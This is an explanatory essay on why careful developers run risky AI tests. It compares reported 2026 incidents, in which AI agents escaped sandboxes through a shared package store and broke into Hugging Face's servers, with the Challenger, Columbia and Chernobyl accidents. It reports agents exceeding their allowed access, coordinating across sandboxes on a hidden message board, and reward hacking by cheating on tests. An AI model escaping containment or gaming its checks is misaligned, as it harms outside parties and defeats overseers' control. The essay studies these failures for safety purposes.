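# Why careful AI developers still run risky tests: incentives, normalisation and safety culture

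## Why testing a dangerous AI model is itself dangerous

The companies that train the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. For these tests, they often switch off some of a model's protections and rely on a sealed computer system to contain the model. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped such a system and broke into another company's servers. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had described three cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and another incident in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

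On 27 June 2026, a security monitor at OpenAI raised an alert about scanning inside the company's research network. Staff traced it to a test of AI agents' hacking ability. The agents had used a shared software store, meant to supply them with program packages, to exchange messages and reach other machines. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents working on the same evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI employs safety staff, publishes a policy on catastrophic risk and was running the test for safety reasons. Explaining why its staff let the test continue requires understanding how organisations make decisions, but also what such a test involves.

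### The parts of a test

A model is a computer program that has learned from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that drew on more than 100 experts, uses "frontier AI" for systems that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, and a frontier model is a model at that level. An agent is a model with tools that let it run programs, create files or browse the web, and it works toward a goal over many steps with little human oversight. A sandbox is a test environment that its builders have tried to seal off from other systems and the internet.

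A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something harmful. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such evaluations, treats dangerous capability as a potential for harm, because actual harm also depends on where the model runs, what its user wants and which filters screen its output. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks in which the model must find a weakness in software and build a working attack on it.

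Reinforcement learning is the part of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, describe how this usually works. The model receives a task and a set of actions it may take, such as running code or clicking buttons. A grader, usually automatic, scores the model's attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring strategies more likely. The reinforcement learning environment is the set of actions plus everything that determines their effect, such as files, programs or a mock website. One example is a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the model must build a table of revenue by region, and a grader compares the result with a reference answer. Developers also use such environments for evaluation, where they record the score instead of using it to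 adjust the model. A habit that earned high scores in training can therefore appear in a safety test.

### Why developers reduce the safeguards

A publicly released model usually has several layers of protection. It is trained to refuse certain requests and given standing instructions to stay within limits. Separate programs called classifiers screen its inputs and outputs, and monitors track what it does. Testing with reduced safeguards means removing some of these layers.

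The reason is measurement. A model that refuses to write an attack reveals nothing about whether it could write one. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) put numbers on this for openly downloadable models, using a simple product:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

A hypothetical model that can correctly answer 70% of hazardous biology questions, but complies with only one request in twenty, scores 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. Most of the real models scored below 0.05 with their safeguards in place. When the researchers removed the safeguards, compliance rose sharply while accuracy held up, and the larger models scored higher. The low scores are accurate only while the safeguards work. Users find wordings that get around them, and anyone who steals a model can remove them.

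OpenAI says it runs ExploitGym without the classifiers that block customers' hacking requests because it wants to know the upper limit of a model's ability and design protections to match. Published risk policies also depend on this measurement, because they commit a developer to particular precautions once a model crosses a threshold. According to News Anyway's *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (2026), OpenAI's policy separates a "High" level of hacking ability, at which a model amplifies existing threats, from a "Critical" level, at which it opens new routes to severe harm. Without tests at full strength, a developer would have to guess which level a model had reached, and might find out only when a criminal got past its refusals. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants developers to treat test environments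 like laboratories for dangerous viruses. In TAG24's *OpenAI model goes rogue during test*, he nevertheless defended testing "with lower guardrails", saying that it shows in advance what models will be able to do.

The need to measure a model's abilities justifies removing refusals and blocking classifiers, which can hide those abilities, but not much else. A monitor that watches a run and halts it does not hide what the model can do. After its incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers to adopt practices that leave the hacking safeguards reduced but still call for a sandbox with no internet access by default, a written statement of what the model may touch, and live monitoring that ends a run when the model strays. Developers have often removed or omitted more than refusals and classifiers. OpenAI acknowledges that its research workloads often lack the protections it gives customers, and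 *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports the view of the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that developers have in many cases put no internal safeguards in place.

### What makes the environment hazardous

A hacking evaluation measures how well a model finds unknown flaws in software, and the sandbox containing the model is also software. The better the model does on the test, the less anyone should trust the sandbox to contain it. Reducing safeguards for the test also removes much of what would keep the model from attacking the wrong target. In preliminary experiments after the intrusion, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software of its public coding product could cut the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to under 1% of its level in the test set-up.

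Developers also want models to persist with hard problems, and give them a long time to do so. OpenAI allowed some ExploitGym agents far more reasoning than its commercial products permit, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox. Anthropic similarly says that hacking evaluations in general create "selection pressure towards persistence and creativity", and testers run them many thousands of times.

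Small risks add up over many runs. If each run carries a chance p of unauthorised access, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one case in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. News Anyway reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 tests and found three cases, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, 10,000 runs would carry a 19% chance of at least one case. This estimate is rough because real runs are not independent. One faulty setting exposes every run that uses it, and agents can pass on what they find. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board, even though they were all in separate sandboxes.

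Finally, isolation tends to be imperfect for mundane reasons. Agents that write software need software packages, so OpenAI let its sandboxes reach an internal package store instead of the open internet. That store was a shared service connected to the outside, and the agents found flaws in it that neither OpenAI nor the supplier knew about. Sealing a test completely is possible but awkward. Jessica Ji, an analyst at the same Georgetown centre as Lohn, told Gold (2026), in *What went wrong*, that it might mean flying engineers to a data centre to plug in directly. In Anthropic's July cases, the models did not have to break out, because an outside firm's test environment was connected to the open internet by mistake. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

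### Reward hacking and tasks with no solution

Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend, explains why a model would try to get out. NIST, the US government's standards institute, described the problem in November 2025. For measurement purposes, it counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, whatever the model understood, because a model that looked up an answer has not shown that it can do the work. In one of NIST's examples, Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught models searching online for the answers to test questions. When it blocked access to Hugging Face, where many of the tests are stored, scores fell by about 15%. So evaluators knew more than seven months before the intrusion that models under test went to Hugging Face for answers, though reading a public page is very different from breaking into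 the company's servers.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often AI models cheat on coding tasks that they can't pass honestly. The researchers altered the automatic checks in two sets of problems to contradict the written task descriptions. They told the models to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a check was faulty, so any pass meant cheating. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, cheated on 54% of tasks in one version built from real software projects and 76% in another. Its rate was as low as 2.9% on simpler, self-contained problems. When the researchers let models flag a faulty task for a human and quit, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, but the option reduced cheating much less in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

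ExploitGym had the same weakness. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and that this 22% of the evaluation made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task may just be very hard, but Barber and Denain report that people who build training tasks treat a pass rate of zero as a warning and look for at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, or for a person who can solve the task unaided. An evaluation that seeks the upper limit of ability has some reason to keep tasks that nobody has solved, but much less reason to keep those that nobody has shown to be solvable.

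### Careful organisations and five explanations

Developers made these choices largely on their own judgement. Gold notes that experiments on dangerous viruses are strictly regulated, but that in July 2026 no comparable rules existed to stop AI agents escaping. Here, a "careful" developer is one that publishes a risk policy, employs safety staff and says openly that its work could end in catastrophe. Whether such developers act as carefully as they profess is disputed, and much depends on their safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how much weight safety gets in daily choices. The term came from the inquiries into the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. Even when a policy states who must approve a model's release, safety culture influences how an on-call engineer responds to an odd alert.

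Competitive pressure is the incentive to move faster or spend less on safety because rivals may get ahead. Staff feel it as production pressure, which includes deadlines, output targets and the consequences of stopping work. Testimony that the schedule influenced a decision would support this explanation for a lapse, as would evidence that the missing precautions were ones that would have taken time. Similar lapses at organisations with nothing to sell would count against it, so government testers are a useful comparison.

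Normalisation of deviance can happen even when nobody is in a hurry. It is the process by which people come to accept a departure from the design or rule as normal because nothing bad has yet followed. The best-known case is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If this process explains an accident, there should be earlier near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but were stopped by luck or a last barrier, and staff should have responded more calmly to each one. The explanation fails if staff were seeing the anomaly for the first time or reacted more strongly each time it recurred.

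An organisation may also warn of catastrophe in public but behave from day to day as if none were possible. Its leaders could be insincere, or they could sincerely believe the warnings without that belief ever affecting budgets, staffing or the power to halt a test. The best evidence of whether an organisation acts on its stated beliefs is what it gave up, and when. Taking precautions that required sacrifice before any public embarrassment suggests that it does, while dropping a promise once it becomes restrictive suggests that it doesn't. Precautions taken after a scandal are weak evidence, since a cynical firm would take them too.

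An event is a plain technical surprise if competent people could not have foreseen it. Whether this one qualifies depends largely on how broadly one describes the hazard. The flaws in OpenAI's package store were new, but models had searched for answers outside their task before. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight can make such signals look clearer than they were, so a fair judgement would require knowing how many similar alerts had come to nothing.

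The most charitable explanation is that the developers understood the hazard and reasonably accepted it to learn about safety. Dan Lahav, head of the security firm Irregular, told TAG24 that researchers must balance aggressive testing against staying safe. He has a stake, since Irregular was Anthropic's partner in the July cases. If developers chose the risk deliberately, there should be evidence that someone with authority weighed it beforehand, ideally in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence and made before an activity starts, that the activity is safe enough. They should also have taken every precaution that would not compromise the measurement. The risk can also fall on people who never accepted it, as with Hugging Face, which had no say in OpenAI's test.

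These explanations can overlap, since people on a tight schedule can easily come to treat anomalies as normal. But the explanations predict different answers to four questions, which apply to a shuttle launch or a reactor test as well as to an AI evaluation.

| Explanation | Were there earlier warnings? | Who could stop the test? | What would stopping have cost? | Was the hazard already known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
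| Competitive pressure | Yes, and the schedule outweighed them | Someone answerable for the schedule | Time or position against rivals | Yes |
| Normalisation of deviance | Several, each without serious harm | Staff who saw no reason to | Possibly very little | Yes, and staff thought it tolerable |
| Gap between beliefs and conduct | Yes, including the organisation's own public ones | Nobody clearly, or staff without backing | Little beside the stated stakes | Yes, in its own publications |
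| Technical surprise | None that stood out from false alarms | Any answer fits | Any answer fits | No |
| Reasonable choice | Yes, and someone weighed them | A named person with a plan for halting | Safety knowledge | Yes, in writing beforehand |

The answers can be no more reliable than the record, and OpenAI itself produced the record of the on-call staff's decision on 27 June. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the intrusion, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that began ten days after the decision.

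## The Challenger launch, 1986: how a known fault became acceptable

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is much better documented. On 28 January 1986, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, questioned the engineers and managers involved and collected their memos and review papers going back to the 1970s. According to its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), the seals failed in a joint between the two lower segments of the right-hand booster, one of the two solid-fuel rockets that helped lift the shuttle. Engineers had known for more than eight years that this type of joint did not behave as designed.

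### A joint that opened when it should have closed

Morton Thiokol, a company with a plant in Utah, built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, some of which crews connected at the launch site with what engineers called field joints. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary that served as backup, sealed each field joint behind a layer of putty that kept off the heat. At ignition, the pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it within a fraction of a second. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

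In a 1977 test, pressure bent the metal parts of the joint away from each other, which loosened the rings just when they needed to be tight. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, said it was unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed. The first, in January 1978, warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo. Thiokol's engineers did not believe the test proved there was a serious problem.

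NASA at first classified the joint as having a backup. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. It changed the classification to "Criticality 1", meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA's rules required such systems to survive one failure, so the shuttle needed a waiver to keep flying. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that launch go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

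### The damage, flight by flight

The shuttle came back from its second flight, in November 1981, with 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) burned out of a primary ring in a field joint. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight. Inspectors never found deeper erosion on a primary ring in a field joint, but damage became more frequent. They found damage to a field joint on only one of the first nine flights, but the Commission's table shows it on six of the next fifteen.

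| Flight | Joint temperature | What inspectors found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F (21°C) | Erosion of a primary ring in a field joint | Left it out of the next top-level review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F (14°C) | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Agreed to fly, accepting that some erosion might recur |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F (12°C) | Soot past the primary ring in two field joints, and heat damage to a secondary ring for the first time | Called the risk acceptable |
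| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F (24°C) | A primary ring in a nozzle joint that had never sealed, and erosion of the secondary ring behind it | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it every time |
| 61-A, October 1985 | 75°F (24°C) | Soot past the primary ring in two field joints, and erosion in a nozzle joint | Left it out of the next top-level review |
| 61-C, January 1986 | 58°F (14°C) | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Did not mention the O-rings in Challenger's readiness reviews |

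After the February 1984 flight, Thiokol calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. This margin of about five per cent became the main argument for continuing to fly.

A safety check was causing some of the damage. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the joint to see whether the rings leaked. At low pressure the putty could hide a bad seal, so they raised the pressure, but the stronger blast made holes in the putty that later let hot gas through to the rings. As the test pressure in the joint that attached the booster's nozzle rose from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and then 200, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew about this side effect but chose the higher pressure because they wanted a leak test they could trust.

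The flight of January 1985 was the coldest yet. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, testified that soot from a leak had turned the grease between the rings as black as coal. Thiokol told Marshall that cold weather made such leaks more likely and that the next flight could leak too, but that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". Its 18-page analysis had shrunk to one page by the time it reached NASA's top-level review, with no mention of temperature. Later that year, Thiokol tested how quickly a squeezed ring sprang back when the metal moved away. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

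In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from the April flight and found that the primary O-ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Only the secondary ring had held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", which barred further flights until someone fixed the fault or justified flying with it. He could also waive the constraint, and did so for the next six flights and then for Challenger's final flight. The briefing at the top-level review on 2 July 1985 attributed the erosion to a faulty leak check. It omitted both the constraint and the fact that the maximum possible erosion under Thiokol's newest model was 0.070 inches.

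### The teleconference

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). They arranged a conference call with Marshall and the launch site, the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. That evening Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown.

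Witnesses described what followed to the Rogers Commission. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives made the decision, and Thiokol came back on the line to recommend launching.

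Lund later explained his change of mind. Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he came to think he had to prove that they would fail, and he couldn't. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to report the matter to his own superiors. The four senior officials Rogers asked, including the launch director and the head of the shuttle programme, all said they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The joint temperature at launch was about 31°F.

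Mulloy and Hardy had some grounds for scepticism. Soot had got past the seals on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted he could not quantify the danger. *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) quoted NASA officials as saying that the engineers' data "didn't hold together". Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, agreed before the Rogers Commission that the data were not totally conclusive, but said they showed things "going in the wrong direction".

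The data were stronger than either side realised, because the people on the call compared only the flights that had suffered damage. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. These figures are for field joints, the kind that failed, and since the boosters from one warm flight sank, the second figure is really three out of 19. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been:

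(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.004, or about 1 in 250

The same calculation still gives about 1 in 90 when limited to the 15 flights after technicians raised the leak-test pressure in the field joints. All four cold flights came after that change, so it might otherwise have explained the pattern. The statistician Edward Tufte has argued that the decision might have been different if Thiokol had presented all the data, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts.

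### Normalisation or a knowing gamble

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying Challenger in the belief that it was a case of misconduct. She ended up arguing something quite different in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the book that made "normalisation of deviance" a common phrase. In her account, NASA and Thiokol went through the same five steps again and again. The flight of February 1984 is a good example:

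1. A danger signal appears. Inspectors find eroded rings in the recovered boosters.
2. Officials recognise it as a problem. Thiokol files a report and Marshall starts tracking the fault.
3. Engineers review the evidence. They compare the predicted maximum of 0.090 inches with the test in which a ring sealed with 0.095 inches missing.
4. Managers formally accept the risk. The top-level review on 30 March approves the next flight.
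5. The shuttle launches and comes home safely, on this occasion with signs of heat on another ring.

The safe return then becomes evidence in the next review. Each decision also changes what counts as normal, because engineers compare new damage with the damage they accepted last time instead of with the original design, which allowed none. The alert that OpenAI's staff investigated in June 2026 and allowed to pass resembles the early steps of this sequence.

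Vaughan thought the wider organisation made the cycle hard to break. People were so used to schedules and cost limits that they no longer noticed the trade-offs they were making. Information also lost detail as it went up the hierarchy, without anyone necessarily meaning to hide it. On her reading, the managers mostly followed NASA's rules, and doing so led to the disaster. On the night before the launch, managers working in the same engineering culture expected numbers, so they gave little weight to an experienced engineer's judgement that something looked wrong.

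The rival view is that managers knew they were gambling. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and so failed to prevent a predictable accident. This supports the rival view only if the managers did know, because someone who merely should have known about a hazard was not gambling on it.

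The best evidence for deciding between the two accounts is what managers believed before the accident. Several testified that they had thought the secondary ring would work in almost all cases, even after the official change of classification in December 1982. Testimony after a disaster can be self-serving, but earlier documents support it. Papers at Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as having a backup long after the change, and the February 1985 review accepted the risk partly because of this supposed redundancy. The engineers were not always the cautious ones, either. In June 1984, Marshall's staff told several Thiokol engineers, including Boisjoly, on a call that the design needed changes. Thiokol's engineers decided that they could not agree that a change was mandatory. Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable flying in normal conditions.

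Other evidence fits the gambling account better. Managers twice left the most worrying facts out of top-level briefings in 1985. That December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell of Thiokol said he wrote the request "because I was asked to do it". Five days before the launch, someone at Marshall marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its recommendation "to accommodate a major customer".

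Vaughan's theory explains the years up to early 1985 well. It is less convincing for the last seven months, when the fault had become routine in formal reviews but increasingly alarmed some of the engineers working on it. Normalisation should have made them calmer. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president that a failure could cost lives. In October, his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!", and by December Ebeling thought that Thiokol should stop shipping motors. He told other members of the seal task force but, he admitted to the Commission, not "the right people". On the final night, production pressure explains more than habit does. In the evening's first call, Thiokol suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon, but a lasting 53°F limit could have disrupted a whole winter of launches. Rivalry could also favour caution, since Boisjoly had warned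 that Thiokol might lose its contract to a competitor if it didn't fix the seals.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. He reported their answers in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. The working engineers said about 1 in 100, while management said about 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

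Small risks add up over repeated flights, as they do over repeated AI tests. If each flight has a probability p of loss, the chance of at least one loss in n flights is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight.

| Risk per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights | Chance of at least one loss in 100 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% (1 in 4,000) | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |

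The same formula shows that the first 24 safe flights were weak evidence of a low risk. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would come home. At management's figure of 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100%. The record therefore favoured management's figure by a factor of only about 1.3, far too little to settle a disagreement in which one estimate was a thousand times the other. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

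Management had a poor basis for its number. Feynman cites a study by a range safety officer, who found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably unachievable. NASA officials dismissed these figures because the rockets had carried no crew, and said the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

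Engineers also disagreed with each other. For the shuttle's liquid-fuelled main engines, engineers at Marshall estimated a risk of 1 in 300, while engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000. Management again said 1 in 100,000.

Feynman also attacked officials' claim, made before Challenger's launch, that the O-rings had a safety factor of three. They based this on gas having burned only a third as far into a ring as it would need to for the ring to fail. He compared it to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it was supposed to carry easily. That bridge has no safety factor, because its designers expected no crack at all. The O-rings had none either, because their erosion meant that the joint was behaving in a way its designers did not understand, and nobody could know whether the erosion would stop at a third the next time.

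He offered two explanations for management's confidence but did not choose between them. NASA may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep its government funding, or managers may have sincerely believed their figure because they barely communicated with their engineers. Either way, people who relied on NASA's assurances, including Christa McAuliffe, the schoolteacher aboard Challenger, could not easily learn what risk they were taking.

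### How people judge a lucky escape

Vaughan and Feynman both describe people taking comfort from flights that had narrowly escaped disaster. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) ran a controlled experiment to test whether individuals do this. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a space project manager whose decisions ended in success, in an escape that depended on luck, or in failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed. An organisation that judges its staff this way gives them little reason to investigate a narrow escape.

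The second set of experiments tested participants' own choices, such as whether to keep driving a simulated Mars rover in dangerous weather. Everyone received data on failures. In one experiment, according to the study's supplementary material, Dillon and Tinsley gave both groups the same text, except that they left out a final paragraph about near misses for the comparison group. People who had read about near misses chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer at the same odds, and this feeling guided their choice. Their estimate of the probability of failure had not necessarily fallen.

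It can be reasonable to feel reassured by a near miss, because engineers learn something about the strength of a backup when it holds. But they also learn that the first barrier can fail, and it is a mistake to ignore that. After the April 1985 flight, managers could say that the secondary ring had worked, but Boisjoly could say that a disaster might have followed if it had failed too.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin used scenarios that included hurricanes and oil rigs in the path of a storm. They found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen became more complacent, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. This extends the original result to other hazards, but two of the three researchers also worked on the original study, so it is not an independent replication.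 It also limits the original claim, since near misses don't always make people reckless. In all these studies, individuals responded to short written scenarios, whereas NASA's decisions came out of committees with test data, contracts and years of shared history. The experiments make Vaughan's mechanism more plausible, but they can't show how much of the Challenger decision it explains.

### Columbia

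After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint, added a third O-ring and heaters, and set up a new safety office at headquarters. The redesigned joints never caused another accident. On 1 February 2003, however, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that a piece of insulating foam weighing less than a kilogram had come off the fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the leading edge of the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing through the hole during re-entry.

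The shuttle's design rules did not allow debris to hit it during launch, but foam had been falling off its fuel tank since the earliest missions. The Board found evidence of foam loss on more than 80% of the flights for which it had pictures. Over the years, NASA's staff had come to treat foam damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster. Managers declined to classify this as an anomaly that they had to resolve before the next launch.

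Once Columbia was in orbit, engineers who had seen film of the foam strike asked for pictures of the wing, but managers turned them down. The Board remarked that these engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. Lund had described the same reversal 17 years earlier. The Board also found schedule pressure, this time from a deadline for the International Space Station. NASA had repaired the joint and added safety staff, but it had made no lasting change to how it treated recurring faults that had not yet killed anyone.

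This is good evidence that the pattern can survive reform, although it's not an independent test of Vaughan's theory. Vaughan testified to the Board and then worked with it on the chapter that compared the two accidents. Investigators who have her theory in mind will naturally look for events that fit it.

### The problem of hindsight

A broader objection is that normalisation is easy to see after an accident. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome judge it more predictable than people who don't. Any large engineering programme accepts many departures from its original design, most of which never hurt anybody, but historians study the few that do. Changing a limit can also be a legitimate response to new evidence. Mulloy told the Commission that the rings could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, up from the earlier figure of 0.095. The higher figure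 came from new tests with hot gas, not from another lucky flight.

The temperature data are open to this objection. The Commission chose the temperature separating cold flights from warm ones after it knew that a cold launch had ended in disaster, and a calculation like the 1 in 250 above is weaker evidence when someone has already looked for the pattern. Damage to the nozzle joints was also common on warm days.

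A proper test of the theory would have to begin before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers would choose systems without regard to which had failed, and write down the original limits for each. They would then record every time an organisation loosened a limit, and whether it did so because of new evidence or just because nothing had gone wrong. People who didn't know the later history should make that judgement. If the theory is right, the systems whose limits were loosened without new evidence should go on to have more accidents than the rest.

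In his appendix, Feynman also examined the main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, and the flight computers, to find out whether the boosters were a special case. He found that standards for the engines had also gradually loosened. NASA originally approved a part for only half the running time that two samples had survived without failing, and the aviation rules it had started from counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades began to crack early, NASA approved them for the full time at which the first cracks had appeared, and later argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure. Feynman saw no such decline in standards for the software. A separate team tested it as a demanding customer would and treated any error it found as very serious, although managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests.

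Feynman found slipping standards in both the solid rocket boosters and the main engines. A booster failure destroyed Challenger, but no main-engine failure destroyed a shuttle in 135 missions. These cases are far too few to measure how much normalisation raises the risk of an accident, but the engines show that it can go on for years without causing one.

An organisation can run a simpler test on itself by stating before each flight what result would make it stop. Thiokol had come close to doing this when it said that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches. By the end of June 1985, its engineers had measured a loss of 0.171 inches, which showed that the model was wrong even without knowledge of what would happen the following January. The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA headquarters heard enough about the seals at a briefing that August to require corrective action before the next flight,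 but NASA launched again eight days later.

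## Chernobyl, 1986: a safety test run with protections switched off

On 26 April 1986, three months after the loss of Challenger, Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of its backup power supply. The explosion spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), published two accounts of the causes. The first, INSAG-1, mostly blamed the operators. The second, INSAG-7, published as the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), gave more weight to the reactor's design and to the people who had known about its faults. INSAG-7 also contains a report by a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg, which examined the operators' actions one by one.

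### An unproven backup

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling pumps need electricity even when the plant loses its power supply. Diesel generators provide it, but they take time to start. The designers of Chernobyl's reactors proposed using the turbine to fill the gap, because it keeps spinning after its steam is cut off and generates some current as it slows. The test on 26 April was meant to show whether this "run-down" could drive the pumps until the generators started.

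The Shteynberg commission thought the plant should have checked this before Unit 4 entered service in December 1983. A trial on Unit 3 in 1982 had failed because the turbine could not supply adequate current for long enough. Engineers modified the equipment and ran more tests in 1984 and 1985, so the 1986 attempt was at least the fourth. By then Unit 4 had run for more than two years with an unproven safety feature. The test therefore had a real safety purpose, and the commission saw nothing wrong with the idea. It faulted the plan's safety measures and concluded that the people who wrote the plan did not know how the reactor would behave under the planned conditions.

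The commission considered it a mistake to treat the test as purely electrical, because it changed the power supply to essential pumps and interfered with protective systems. The commission believed that the reactor's designers and the regulator should approve such tests, but found that national rules did not oblige the plant's managers to seek that approval. A second Soviet group, under A. A. Abagyan, pointed out that the plant's own procedures required outside clearance for changes that affected nuclear safety. In any case, no independent body had studied the state the reactor ended up in.

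### The delay and the fall in power

Unit 4 was due to shut down for maintenance, and operators began to reduce its power just after one in the morning on 25 April. By 03:47 it was producing 1,600 megawatts of heat, half its full power. At 14:00, as the test plan required, they disconnected the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks. The controller of the Kiev electricity grid then asked the plant to keep generating. Unit 4 ran at half power until 23:10, and nobody reconnected the emergency cooling. The night shift took over at midnight and had to run the test.

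At 00:28, while the crew were switching from one automatic control system to another, the reactor's power dropped from about 500 megawatts to 30. The test plan required 700. INSAG first called the drop an operator error, but INSAG-7 noted later Soviet accounts that gave the cause as unknown or said the control system had not worked properly.

When a reactor's power falls, xenon-135, a by-product of the nuclear reaction, builds up in the fuel and absorbs the neutrons that keep the reaction going. To overcome this, the operators pulled out more of the control rods, which also absorb neutrons. By about 01:00 they had raised the power to 200 megawatts but could not get it any higher, and they went ahead with the test anyway.

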